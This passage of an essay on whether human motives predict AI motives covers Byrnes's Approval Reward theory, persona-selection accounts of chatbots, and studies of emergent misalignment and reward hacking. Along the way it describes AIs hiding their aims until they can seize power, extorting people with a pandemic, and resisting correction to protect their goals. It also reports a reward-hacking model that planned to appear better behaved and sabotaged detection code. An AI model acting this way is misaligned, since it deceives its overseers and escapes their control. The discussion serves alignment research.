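In the simplest version, the AI receives a reward of 1 at the end of every task, whatever the quality of its work, with perhaps a small bonus for doing well. If it would not risk more than a 1 percent chance of losing that reward for anything else on offer, it has little reason to rebel unless it is very confident of winning. According to the proposal, this could fail if the AI gets lazy once it has enough reward, or if it doesn't believe the promise. It could also fail if nine-tenths of the AI's motivation is a desire for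 reward and one-tenth is an ambition to take power, because satisfying the desire for reward could leave the ambition as its main motive. When the author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of payments, it mostly denied having preferences of this kind.

The author remarks that such desires are more neutral than shameful, as hunger is. This reverses the social verdict on the same piece of machinery. Described as an addict, a reward-seeking AI seems to need a cure, and described as hungry, it seems to need a meal. Neither word tells us which would work. The difference that matters is factual: eating reduces hunger for a while, but taking a drug often strengthens the craving. The proposal includes a way to look for this difference, by repeatedly offering an AI a choice between a certain payment and a gamble on a larger one, to see whether any certain amount is enough. (Researchers have also measured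 addiction-like behavior in language models.)

### A short checklist

These checks are for any story that predicts an AI's motives from what a person would do:

1. **Hold self-image constant.** Rewrite the story so that the people you admire would think equally well of you whichever option you chose, and so would you. In the e-cigarette story, asthma is then the only reason left to switch.
2. **Name the object of the desire.** Write down whether the person wants the cigarette, its taste, the calm that follows, or reward stripped of all of these. The massage-chair story failed here, because the pessimist wrote "good feeling on your body" where his argument needed "reward".
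3. **Reverse the social verdict.** Let your friends admire smokers and sneer at vaping, or call the desire hunger instead of addiction. This catches feelings that you only thought you had set aside in the first step.
4. **See whether the intuition survives.** If your answer changed along the way, don't use it to predict an AI that lacks social instincts. If it didn't change, look for the mechanism behind it, remembering that disgust or some other human reaction could still be responsible, and find out whether the AI has that mechanism.

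## Asking whether an agent trained by reward has the same cause

A program that learns mainly from reward works like a person in some ways. It has a value function and assigns credit, and a capable one also plans. AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, is a narrow example. An idealized utility maximizer is simpler, with one fixed goal. Neither gets a reward for being well thought of unless somebody adds one, and Byrnes theorizes that such a reward is the source of most human second-order desires. Without it, the agent would need some other reason to like or dislike its own desires.

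### What wanting something does

Byrnes's argument in *6 reasons* starts from the effects of an agent's wanting something, which he calls X:

- **(1)** The agent may act on the desire and get X, along with whatever tends to come with X.
- **(2A)** Others may be able to read the agent's mind and respond to the desire.
- **(2B)** The agent's own reward function may read its thoughts and respond to the desire.

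A planning agent judges things, including its own desires, by their expected results. To illustrate (1) by itself, suppose X is worth 10 to the agent, and wanting X raises its chance of getting X from 10 percent to 60 percent. Wanting X is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If X were worth −10, wanting it would be worth −5. The value of wanting X always has the same sign as the value of X, because it is the value of X multiplied by the increase in probability. So the agent wants to want what it already wants, and its second-order desire simply follows from its first-order one. An agent that sought reward would approve of its reward-seeking because it sought reward.

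A person can want X but wish she didn't because of what comes with it. The gambler described earlier wishes she didn't love gambling, because she may lose her house. Say the thrill is worth 10 to her and the likely loss is worth −12. Wanting to bet is then worth 0.5 × (10 − 12) = −1, so she would rather not want it. But a good planner with the same numbers would foresee the loss and not bet, so it would gain nothing by removing the desire. The gambler's wish makes sense because she expects to bet against her better judgment. Only in an ideal planner would wanting to want X exactly match wanting X. Any real trained agent probably has some habits that its planning doesn't fully control, and it might well want to drop a bad one, but only because the habit got in the way of its other aims.

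Case (2A), mind readers, could apply to an AI. If its developers could read its goals from its internal workings, it would have a reason to prefer goals they liked. Byrnes sets this case aside, saying it has its own issues. One is that the AI would benefit just as much from goals that only appeared acceptable when the developers inspected them. The case also applies a little to people, since most of us are imperfect at hiding our intentions.

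Approval Reward is supposed to work through (2B). When the smoker pictures herself as a smoker, she immediately feels bad, whether or not she lights up or anyone finds out. Because this reward responds to her desire to smoke and not to the cigarette, it can be negative while the cigarette's reward is positive. Byrnes doesn't think the usual theory of utility maximizers allows for this. A utility maximizer's goals normally concern the state of the world, and its thoughts matter only as a means to those goals.

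### Two desires and ten units to spend

Conflicting desires are not enough to make an agent fight itself. Byrnes illustrates this with an agent whose utility is the sum of two logarithms:

U = ln *x* + ln *y*

Here *x* and *y* are the amounts of two things the agent wants. If it has 10 units to spend, spending 5 on each gives ln 5 + ln 5 = 3.22, while spending 9 on one and 1 on the other gives ln 9 + ln 1 = 2.20. A logarithm rises more slowly as the amount grows, so the agent always does best by splitting its budget evenly.

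The agent is torn in the sense that it can't spend the same unit on both *x* and *y*, but it has no reason to disown either desire. If it deleted its desire for *y*, its later self would spend almost everything on *x*. It has to judge that edit by its current desires, under which 9.99 units of *x* and 0.01 of *y* are worth −2.30.

Byrnes is tentative about this and considers whether one desire might eliminate the other, since the agent could get more *x* by no longer wanting *y*. In the example, the part of its score that comes from *x* would rise from ln 5 = 1.61 to ln 10 = 2.30. If some part of the agent cared only about *x* and briefly controlled the editing tools, it would make the change. The outcome in which both desires survive therefore assumes that one formula makes the decision. A learned value function may be messier, particularly if shard theory is right and different tendencies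 take control in different situations. One desire might then erase another. Even so, the two desires would have equal standing, whereas the smoker thinks of one side of her conflict as herself.

To get something like the smoker, we have to add a term. This is an illustration and not Byrnes's own model. First change the formula slightly, so that having none of something isn't infinitely bad:

U = ln(1 + *x*) + ln(1 + *y*)

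An even split now gives 3.58, and spending everything on *x* gives 2.40. We then subtract a penalty *s* for as long as the agent wants *y*, whether or not it acts on that desire. If *s* is more than about 1.2, the agent will want to lose its desire for *y*, even though it still enjoys *y* as much as before. If *s* is smaller, the agent will put up with the desire. The size of *s* doesn't depend on *y*. Byrnes thinks *s* comes mostly from approval in people, and an agent with a behaviorist reward function would have an *s* of zero.

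Whether an AI has Approval Reward also affects what happens when it thinks about its own motives. Byrnes expects an AI without it to get little from reflection except better ways of obtaining *x* and *y*, although it could still run into trouble if it learned that what it wanted doesn't quite exist. An AI with Approval Reward might change as much as people do when they turn against their urges, or more, because it could edit itself more easily. Sharing this human cause would therefore make second thoughts possible, but it would also make the AI's eventual aims harder to predict.

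### Letting one's values change

Most people expect their values to change and think this is fine. They regard such change as growth in themselves, but call it brainwashing in others when they dislike the result. Byrnes explains our acceptance of change by the same mechanism. If the desires we endorse are roughly those that would impress people we admire, and those people admire open-mindedness, we will want to be open to change. The mechanism does not push us to keep our present desires.

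Without it, the echo leads an AI to preserve its goals. An AI that wants to cure cancer also wants to keep wanting this until the job is done. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the human parallel of a man years into a nuclear disarmament project that is going well. When someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is, he refuses because he wants the project to succeed.

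Byrnes doesn't think an agent would get used to change even if its programmers had altered its reward function many times, because it would judge each new alteration by the desires it had at the time. It would protect its desires, but not necessarily its reward function. For example, an agent that wanted reward would rewrite its reward function to return infinity, while making sure that it continued to want reward.

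*Perils* itself raises the best objection, which is that smart, ambitious and self-aware people can still be glad that their desires have changed. Preserving desires is therefore a strong default but not a certainty. An agent may have desires besides its long-term aim, and some could lead it to accept or even seek change. A cynic would answer that people call themselves older and wiser because they had no choice about changing. If so, the human example is weaker than it looks, since an AI might well have a choice. The argument for preservation is also strongest for aims about the distant future. It gives little reason to expect preservation in an AI that only wants to do well on its current task, though Byrnes doubts that such an AI could accomplish much.

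### Deferring to those one helps

Christiano once said that if normal people were trying to help some creatures, and the creatures really disliked how they were being helped, the people would suggest something else. Byrnes agrees and attributes this to Approval Reward. An AI without it might still want the creatures to be healthy, but would treat their dislike of a medicine as a practical problem, like a bottle that is hard to open. AI researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Some people think corrigibility is unnatural for a capable agent with goals, and Byrnes thinks they are right about agents that lack Approval Reward.

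A reader suggested that a clever agent might arrive at something like Approval Reward on its own. The world has more variables than anyone can model, but doing what your community would approve of is a simple rule that usually works. For example, a diner might tip a waiter he never expects to see again, and later that day the waiter might save him from a mugger.

Byrnes replied with the example of his own rule of wearing boots in the snow. As he got older he learned why it was a good rule, and now he sometimes leaves the boots at home, which works better than always wearing them. A smart agent would treat deference the same way, deferring by default until it saw that deference no longer served its goals.

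His account of why people have the drive supports the same conclusion. People often fail to do what they know is good for them in the long run. Those who can't feel pain, for example, are often very careless about injury, even though they know it will harm them later. An innate dislike of pain protects people better than this knowledge does. An innate wish to be liked may likewise be better than planning at keeping allies, so a better planner would have less need for either motive.

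The reader's argument holds as long as an agent can't tell which of its actions people will discover or whose help it will need. Early AI agents may often be in that position. But an agent has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident about these things, which is when people would most want it to defer.

### Planning without applause

An 18-year-old decides to become a doctor in fifteen years and signs up for a chemistry class. This is hard to explain with textbook reinforcement learning, in which agents normally discount later rewards. If a reward loses 1 percent of its value for each day of delay, a reward fifteen years away retains only about 10⁻²⁴ of its value. The daily discount would have to be about 0.013 percent for it to retain half. The student has also never been a doctor, so she has no past reward to learn from. Byrnes concludes that something must be rewarding her now,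 and he claims that it is almost always pride, which she feels when she tells her friends about the plan or imagines telling them. He says the same about someone saving up for a car.

The first step of a long plan normally brings approval, so people become suspicious when it doesn't. Byrnes's example is earning to give, which means taking a high-paying job to donate the money. Outsiders tend to assume that the person really wants the salary and status. Byrnes thinks the practice has become more common because a community now admires it. He sees a similar pattern in films, where unconventional plans mostly belong to villains, while the hero drops everything to help the friend in front of him.

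An agent that has preferences about the future and no Approval Reward would choose most of its actions for their eventual results. It wouldn't need encouragement along the way, and people who looked for an immediate benefit to the agent wouldn't find one.

One reader objected that a concept that explains saving for a car can be stretched to explain almost anything, and he couldn't see what it predicted that other explanations didn't. The objection seems largely right about the car, because on Byrnes's own account, a value function can make a plan feel good simply because the plan leads to something good. In the same discussion, he describes someone who enjoys a restaurant and goes back a month later, and who needs no admirers to work out the holiday bus schedule and a detour around some construction. Byrnes also told another reader that this kind of planning accounts for most of what humanity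 has achieved, and that his claim is about how a typical person spends most of the day.

Another reader pointed out that people mostly satisfy one appetite after another instead of maximizing anything, so a maximizer would seem strange even if nobody cared about approval. Byrnes accepted that there are more reasons than the ones he lists. The dispute doesn't affect his forecast that an AI could plan without seeking approval, only his weaker claim about why such planning seems sinister to us.

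### Norms, institutions and Matthew Barnett

Byrnes thinks institutions only have to be good enough, because something like 99 percent of people take pride in following norms and will spend their own time and money punishing those who break them. People who live in well-run countries tend to think instead that good institutions keep everyone honest.

He asks readers to imagine a society without this. You couldn't simply trust the company that installed your burglar alarm, even if it had a good reputation, because the people vouching for it might be in on a scheme. You would also have to ask who counts the votes and who has the weapons. Designers of cryptocurrency systems do work under such assumptions, and he observes that their self-governing organizations have done little of note in a decade outside their own networks. Giving a corrupt country a good constitution doesn't make it well governed,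 either. He expects none of the AIs he has in mind to care about norms for their own sake. For a world full of them, he would drop the word "norm" and ask which rules would survive defectors, including those among the enforcers.

This part of *6 reasons* grew out of a 2024 exchange with Matthew Barnett, who thinks incentives explain far more of human behavior than innate motives do. In Barnett's view, people seldom plot against one another because societies kept adjusting their rules until plotting seldom benefited the plotter. Property rights and contracts came first, on this account, and people learned to care about them afterward. When cheating does start to benefit people, many of them cheat, as students did once ChatGPT could write their essays.

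Barnett also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not merely because they want different things. If the law let it own property and trade, even a paperclip maximizer about as capable as a human would do better to buy paperclips than to steal them. Stealing could lead to prison or deactivation, which would interrupt its production. Barnett makes an exception for agents that value stealing for its own sake, but he expects these to be rare.

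Byrnes replied with the example of a pandemic. AIs don't get sick, so some of them would profit from one. Suppose an AI could expect to double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. If getting caught would cost it everything (an assumption added here to complete the calculation), it would end up with an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth. An AI that cares only about the average would release the disease. Fearon's reasoning implies that there should be a bargain both sides prefer. That bargain exists, but it is extortion, because people would pay the AI not to release the disease and it could ask for more five minutes later.

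Barnett replied that in the near future a pandemic would cause a recession and provoke fierce retaliation. Later, humans might have too little power to be worth attacking, much as hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today. People destroy wild animals without meaning to, but unlike those animals, people can negotiate, sign contracts and perhaps enhance themselves. AIs might also want a rule that protects the less capable, since newer AIs will one day surpass them. He accepted that some extortion could happen but still expected people to be better off than if AI had never existed.

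Their disagreement depends heavily on how likely a capable AI is to get caught. If that chance were 60 percent in the pandemic example, the AI would end up with 0.8 times its wealth on average, and Barnett would be right that crime doesn't pay. But if the enforcers are AIs that don't care about the rules either, an offender can bribe them. So Barnett's view seems fairly plausible for a world in which a few such AIs live among many people, while Byrnes's seems more plausible for a world run mostly by AIs. The students' behavior is awkward for both views because it shows that incentives can quickly overcome people's pride in a norm, and that rules fail quickly when nobody can detect a violation. Byrnes's figure of 99 percent is an estimate.

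### Using people as tools

Most people see callous manipulation of others as abnormal. Byrnes theorizes that this is because the thought of someone else's suffering or contempt is itself unpleasant. An agent without that reaction would see a person as another complicated mechanism it could learn to operate, like a car engine.

This claim provoked the angriest reply to *6 reasons*. The reader pointed out that the only kind of mind we know of with human-level general intelligence is deeply social. To the reader, Byrnes seemed to have it backward when he treated ruthlessness as the natural state of a smart mind and human decency as the exception that needs explaining. The reader added that an AI capable of outwitting civilization would have to understand people very well, and that in the only case we know, such understanding is closely tied to empathy.

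Byrnes answered that people separate understanding others from caring about them all the time. He estimated that about 1 percent of people are more or less sociopathic, and said the rest can still understand an enemy without caring about him. For example, jailers lock the doors because they know that prisoners want to leave, and people who tortured heretics relied on the heretics having feelings.

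Byrnes also gives an argument that doesn't rely on humans. He grants that there is no reason to expect a random thing, such as a rock, to be ruthless, but objects that minds don't appear at random. An AI that can found a company and run it for years must have some way of finding actions that work. It could imitate people or use know-how that programmers put in by hand, but he thinks neither can take it far beyond what people already know. Otherwise it has to search for actions that achieve its goal, and such a search gives no weight to anything the goal leaves out. AlphaZero finds its moves this way, and he says nobody knows how to make a superhuman Go player by any other method.

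The argument from search is the stronger of the two. The jailer shows that a mind can understand people without caring about them, but the jailer has social drives and has only turned them off for prisoners. Sociopaths are better evidence because their social drives seem weak from the start. Still, all these people have much the same brain design, and neither side can infer much about other designs from one example. Whether the argument from search applies to a particular AI depends on how much of its ability comes from search rather than from imitating people.

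### Whether companies would choose tamer designs

The commenter mentioned earlier, who trusts the history of engineering more than comparisons with humans, agreed that systems like AlphaZero are scary but doubted that companies would want them. He argued that a business can't rely on a product it can't understand or steer, and that even a 1 percent chance of severe failure is terrible for most purposes. He therefore expected market pressure to favor predictable AI.

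Byrnes gave three reasons for doubt. A dangerous AI that was smart enough would behave well until it could do something irreversible, just as people planning a coup don't talk about it. A company could make money from an AI it knew was misaligned, until the AI became powerful enough to take over. And researchers like building impressive things even when they are unprofitable.

Byrnes once worked at a firm that made guidance systems for nuclear weapons. Its engineering methods required knowing the system and its surroundings extremely well, and exactly what the system should do in every situation. He doesn't see how anyone could know this about millions of AIs running a business. The reader thought that companies could learn much of this by sorting tasks into categories and building realistic simulations, and that this work would pay for itself.

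Market pressure probably removes faults that customers can see. Another commenter remarked that this pressure rewards companies for not frightening customers and regulators, even if they build things that should frighten them. Byrnes's first reason is hard to test because it concerns an AI that would behave well and so look like a success.

### Rewarding a robot for following rules

If people have a useful motive that AI lacks, engineers could try to build it in. The obvious method is to press a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes expects this to make the robot want to be noticed following the rules, but not to take pride in following them. He expects this even if the trainer presses the button secretly, so that the robot doesn't simply come to want the button pressed. The reward depends on what the trainer sees, so the robot loses no reward for a violation she misses,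 as in the earlier example of the two cues. The reward also doesn't depend on how the robot thinks of itself, whereas a proud person gets a reward even when alone.

*Perils* illustrates the difference with a story about Omega, an all-powerful being that offers you a button. On the first day, pressing it puts a speck of dust in the eye of one alien, so far away that nothing there can ever affect you, and saves 100,000 people from HIV. You press it. The offers then get steadily worse. On the tenth day, pressing the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens and get your spouse a small bubble tea. You refuse, even though nobody would ever know.

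An AI with a behaviorist reward function faces a similar series of temptations, and each small unnoticed violation can make it bolder. Omega's early offers don't have this effect on you, because the thought of the dying aliens hurts immediately, however far away they are.

Byrnes has changed his mind about part of the explanation. He had suggested that the brain learns what counts as a fellow creature when real people are present, then pauses this learning so that it doesn't unlearn compassion when they are absent. This led him to associate pausing the learning of desires with not being ruthless. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says this was a mistake, because pausing by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. The important feature of Omega's case is that the reward responds to the belief that the aliens are happy.

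### What it would take to build in social drives

The 2026 notes assume that someone has built a ruthless, brain-like AGI, that other groups are at most a year or two behind, and that the programmers ask Byrnes what reward function to write. He describes three ingredients. First, the AI needs concepts of human emotions that the reward function can locate, perhaps because programmers find and label them after the AI has watched a great deal of video. Second, it has to use these concepts when it thinks about people, and detectors for faces and speech could encourage this. Third, it has to talk with real people whose approval it wants. Programmers could choose these people, unlike parents, who can't choose whom their teenagers admire. A good model of human emotions would help with the first ingredient, but Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon.

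Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to counter this by making the AI take pride in being honest and in respecting what people want. Byrnes argues that very weak sympathy would have no effect and very strong sympathy would override every other motive, so some strength in between should work. That doesn't quite follow, because the strength at which sympathy starts to have an effect could also be the strength at which it overrides the other motives. He concedes that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength.

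Byrnes also worries that the AI might feel as little for humans as most of us feel for bacteria, or that it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Another worry is that the desire for approval may only restrain people who can catch and shame one another, and humans couldn't do that to an AI with overwhelming power. But he notes that some people care how they would look to a cartoon character. They can't gain anything by deceiving the character or brainwashing it into liking them, so this kind of motive doesn't depend on getting caught. He concludes that such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if they arise in the right way.

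Readers of *6 reasons* asked whether an AI could game its own approval signal. One said this is hard for people because they can't edit their own minds, but that an AI might be able to. Another said he had done it without any editing, by replacing the imagined person whose approval he sought with a fictional figure of his own choosing. Afterward he felt pride in selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and the deaths of people he loved hardly affected him. This is one person's report, but it describes the failure that would matter in an AI, because the signal kept working after he changed whose approval it tracked.

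A third reader raised the related problem that an AI might care no more about human approval than people care whether birds approve of their lunch. Byrnes replied that this can only be discussed together with a detailed design. He said he has strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in an AGI but no proof that it can't.

He tentatively chooses the frank, truth-seeking AI described earlier, which would study the dangers of more powerful AI and tell people what it finds. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that his other options seem worse. He considered an AI that solves the problem on its own, but it would almost certainly escape human control, and everything would then depend on its values. An AI that helps people with whatever they are doing would, in his view, tend to flatter them, because most people don't find it kind or helpful when someone keeps insisting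 that they are wrong.

He also describes a dilemma that he hasn't solved. If programmers keep updating an AI's desires from their labels of good and bad, the AI will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will still change, and eventually its old desires will no longer mean what they used to. When forced to choose, he leans toward continuing to update, which is how people already live.

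A commenter proposed avoiding social drives and instead making AIs risk-averse, an idea he took from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. The agent with logarithmic utility has a strong form of this preference. It would refuse the pandemic gamble because it could lose everything, which would give it a utility of negative infinity.

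Byrnes objected with a case in which an AI has to advise people on stopping someone else's dangerous AI. It can rebel with a 50 percent chance of success, give honest advice that people may not follow, or give pleasant but useless advice that is sure to earn it $500. If the AI is cautious enough to choose the $500 over rebelling, it will also choose the pleasant advice over the honest advice, for the same reason. The commenter thought later payments could fix this, but Byrnes pointed out that if the advice fails, nobody will be left to pay or be paid.

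For his next project, Byrnes wants to find out how differences in people's innate drives produce different adult personalities. Some people with human social instincts are honest and considerate and others are not, so engineers who wanted to copy those instincts would have to know why.

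## Asking the same of language models trained on human text

A language model that has only learned to predict text will probably continue "I've smoked for twenty years, and I wish" with something like "I had never started". The model has no craving, and no admirers whose opinion could make smoking feel shameful. It produces the sentence because many smokers have written similar ones. The model could therefore express a smoker's regret even if it had no Approval Reward.

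### Copying without wanting to

People also pick up regrets and manners from one another, but Byrnes thinks they do so by a different process. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and its predictions then become its output. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says that nothing in human brains works like it. A boy may know exactly which swear word his father is about to use, but that is a prediction about sounds. To say the word himself, he has to send commands to his own throat and tongue. No simple rule turns the prediction into those commands, so he needs some reason to try, such as admiring his father.

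A language model can reproduce human behavior accurately even if the behavior has a different cause in the model. Bartha requires that something in a good analogy connect the shared features with the inferred one. That requirement can still be met here, because human guilt produced words that then shaped the model. This weakens the earlier conclusion about the chatbot that apologizes. In human writing, people who apologize sincerely often take more care afterward, so a model may reproduce the care along with the apology, whether or not it feels guilt.

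A model can only copy people as accurately as the text records them, though. People probably write more about their struggles with cigarettes than about the ones they enjoyed without a second thought, and someone who smoked while writing a resolution to quit left a record only of the resolution. A model trained on such text might express more regret than smokers actually feel.

### A character in every conversation

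Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggested describing a chatbot as playing a part. Developers put a hidden preamble before the conversation that introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues the script with what such a character would plausibly say. We can then talk about the character's beliefs and fears without claiming that the network has any.

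Shanahan and colleagues think that many characters are possible when a conversation with a language model begins, and that each exchange rules some out. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object. When you give up, it names something that fits all its answers. If you regenerate that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have chosen one at the start.

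Suppose a chatbot expresses the smoker's kind of regret by saying it is ashamed of wanting reward. If little in the conversation had fixed its character, regenerating the reply several times should therefore produce some replies that express shame and others that express contentment. Shanahan and colleagues propose a similar test for falsehoods. A model that is making something up will give very different answers each time, while one that has learned a wrong fact will keep repeating it.

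Shanahan and colleagues apply the idea to the fear of death. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that, if forced to choose, it would probably put its own survival before his. Most of the people who say "I" in the training text have bodies that can die, and science fiction includes machines that fight to stay switched on, so a model has many examples to draw on when it writes such a line. But the character it plays would still need some idea of what to preserve. It might try to protect the servers, every running copy, or only the present conversation. People in danger seldom face that question, so human intuition doesn't help answer it. Shanahan and colleagues also warn that a chatbot with access to email could do real damage while merely playing a frightened machine.

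They wrote about base models, meaning models before any training by reward, and said it was unclear how later training would affect their account. They did note a finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that some training on human feedback made models more likely to express a wish to survive.

### The assistant as a selected persona

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since published an account that covers the later training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) accept that pre-training teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters. They add that later training mostly selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. On this view, which they don't claim to have invented, one can predict much of what a chatbot does by asking what the Assistant would do.

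*The persona selection model* treats every training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model starts with a probability of 97 percent that the Assistant is careful, 2 percent that it is careless and 1 percent that it is malicious. In one training example, a user asks for code and the answer contains an unrequested security hole. Suppose a careful assistant would write such an answer 1 percent of the time, a careless one 30 percent and a malicious one 60 percent. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching rate and rescaling gives about 45 percent for careful and 28 percent for each of the other two. After a second such example, the figures are about 2, 33 and 65 percent. If the user had asked for code with a security hole, all three assistants would have supplied it, so the probabilities would not have changed.

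This gives human psychology a use that doesn't depend on AIs sharing human drives. A developer choosing an answer to train a model on should ask what sort of person would give it. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say that it has no instructions, or that it can't discuss them. Both replies keep the instructions confidential, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to produce an Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

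Several odd behaviors suggest that chatbots get human traits by copying. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning got worse when it did. Rewarding it for playing well would, if anything, have trained the panic away. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it must not reveal its secret goal, the model said the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is the stock example of an AI's goal in stories about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any of Claude's training rewarded it. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about treating a chatbot's confession as evidence of its motives.

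Chatbots also make mistakes no person would, such as declaring that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is trying to portray a competent Assistant but lacks the ability, like an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but using it freely would make the theory very hard to refute, since human-like behavior would count in the theory's favor and all other behavior would be attributed to the model's lack of ability.

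Anthropic makes a stronger claim in *The persona selection model*, a short public companion piece. It calls human-like behavior the default and says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

### Where the two accounts part

Both accounts let us talk about a character's desires while doubting that the network has any. They differ on how much of the character persists between conversations. If it is role-play "all the way down", as Shanahan and colleagues put it, the character depends on the text so far, and a user can talk the model into playing a different one. Marks and colleagues agree that the text matters, but they expect later training to make the model more likely to play one character across conversations. That character's traits would then predict the model's behavior in situations it wasn't trained for.

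In one reported experiment, a language model reads a message in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, Claude will work out a dice probability, a task it likes; if it lands tails, Claude will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, so the next word is part of the user's message, not the Assistant's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variations of the message, the trained model systematically favored the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the base model it came from usually gave each side a probability of about half.

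A neutral simulator of coin-flipping users would not do that. But the result doesn't show what has the preference. The network itself may now have the Assistant's preferences, it may instead have learned to predict stories that end the way the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to every character it plays. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system, and any goals belong to the character running on it.

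The hardest case for anyone relying on human psychology is an intermediate one, in which the model switches between characters. Suppose developers train a well-informed chatbot to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a character, Alice, who knows what happened and lies. Or it might play Alice most of the time but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's answers would mislead users even though no character is lying, so looking for signs of a guilty conscience would find nothing.

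Philosophers have also debated how to describe this. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes David Chalmers as saying that Claude doesn't role-play the Assistant but "realizes" it. Lindsey responded by asking what the model is doing when it fills in John F. Kennedy's side of a transcript, since it would be strange to say that it realizes Kennedy. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers credits chat systems with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", and ties each system to a conversation thread. A forecaster doesn't need to settle the terminology. The practical difference is that the Assistant, unlike Kennedy, returns the next time anyone opens a chat.

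The Assistant character that a language model plays may not resemble anyone in particular, however. The essay *LLMs roleplay characters* complains that the major developers other than Anthropic put essentially no effort into making the Assistant a consistent character. It has to be truthful, cheerful, inoffensive, and ready to refuse certain requests, and perhaps to deny having feelings. If no human fits that description, asking what such a person would want won't help a forecaster much.

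### What a bad habit implies about its owner

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding exchanges in which a user asked for ordinary help and received code with an undisclosed security hole. The examples didn't mention ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave answers hostile to human interests, such as that AI should enslave humanity, about 20 percent of the time. The original GPT-4o never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

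They also trained a model on the same insecure code, changing only the user's request, which now said the code was for a computer security class. That model gave practically no hostile answers, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect.

This is close to what the persona account predicts, and later experiments fit it too. When Betley's group trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, giving the number of American states as 38. A team at OpenAI led by Miles Wang examined GPT-4o after hostile training and found an internal pattern that was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made it behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behavior was enough to correct a misbehaving model.

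The persona account explains the direction of the spread better than its size. In the arithmetic above, two bad examples were enough to make the malicious Assistant the most likely character, and 6,000 would have made it nearly certain. Yet GPT-4o answered normally most of the time, even on questions chosen to expose the effect. I invented only three characters and left out many others that fit the training data just as well, such as one who writes bad code but is otherwise ordinary.

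A competing explanation, which involves no character, is that "be harmful" may be easier for a network to learn than "be harmful about medicine". In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They could also train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add pressure to keep the rest of its behavior fixed. Without that pressure, the model learned the general change, which was more efficient. A defender of personas can answer that a general readiness to harm is a character trait. The bird-name result supports the persona view a little, because the training involved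 nothing harmful and the model still took on a whole period of history. But the model may only have been guessing what kind of document it was in, which needn't involve any picture of itself.

### When cheating spreads, and when it spreads less

Betley's examples were artificial, and a developer would be unlikely to train on them by accident. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that used real training tasks. They first gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew a model could cheat on. One way to cheat was to make the program quit early and send the signal that the testing software treats as success.

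The model learned to hack its reward, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained or rewarded. In about half its responses to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to look better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of trials. Standard safety training with ordinary chats made it behave well in such chats, but some of the misconduct continued when it worked on longer tasks with tools.

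They then repeated the training with an added instruction that effectively permitted hacking. The model still hacked in more than 99 percent of cases, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues explain it by analogy with a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play.

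A more mundane explanation is that the model linked its bad behavior to the sentence that was always present when it cheated, and behaved better once that sentence was gone. Models can learn this sort of link. When Betley's group trained one to write insecure code only if a particular trigger word appeared in the request, its hostile answers also appeared mainly with that word. On this view, an irrelevant sentence might work as well as one giving permission, whereas on the persona view the effect depends on the sentence's meaning. Both explanations could be true, and a developer who wants to rely on inoculation for new kinds of misconduct needs to know how much each contributes.

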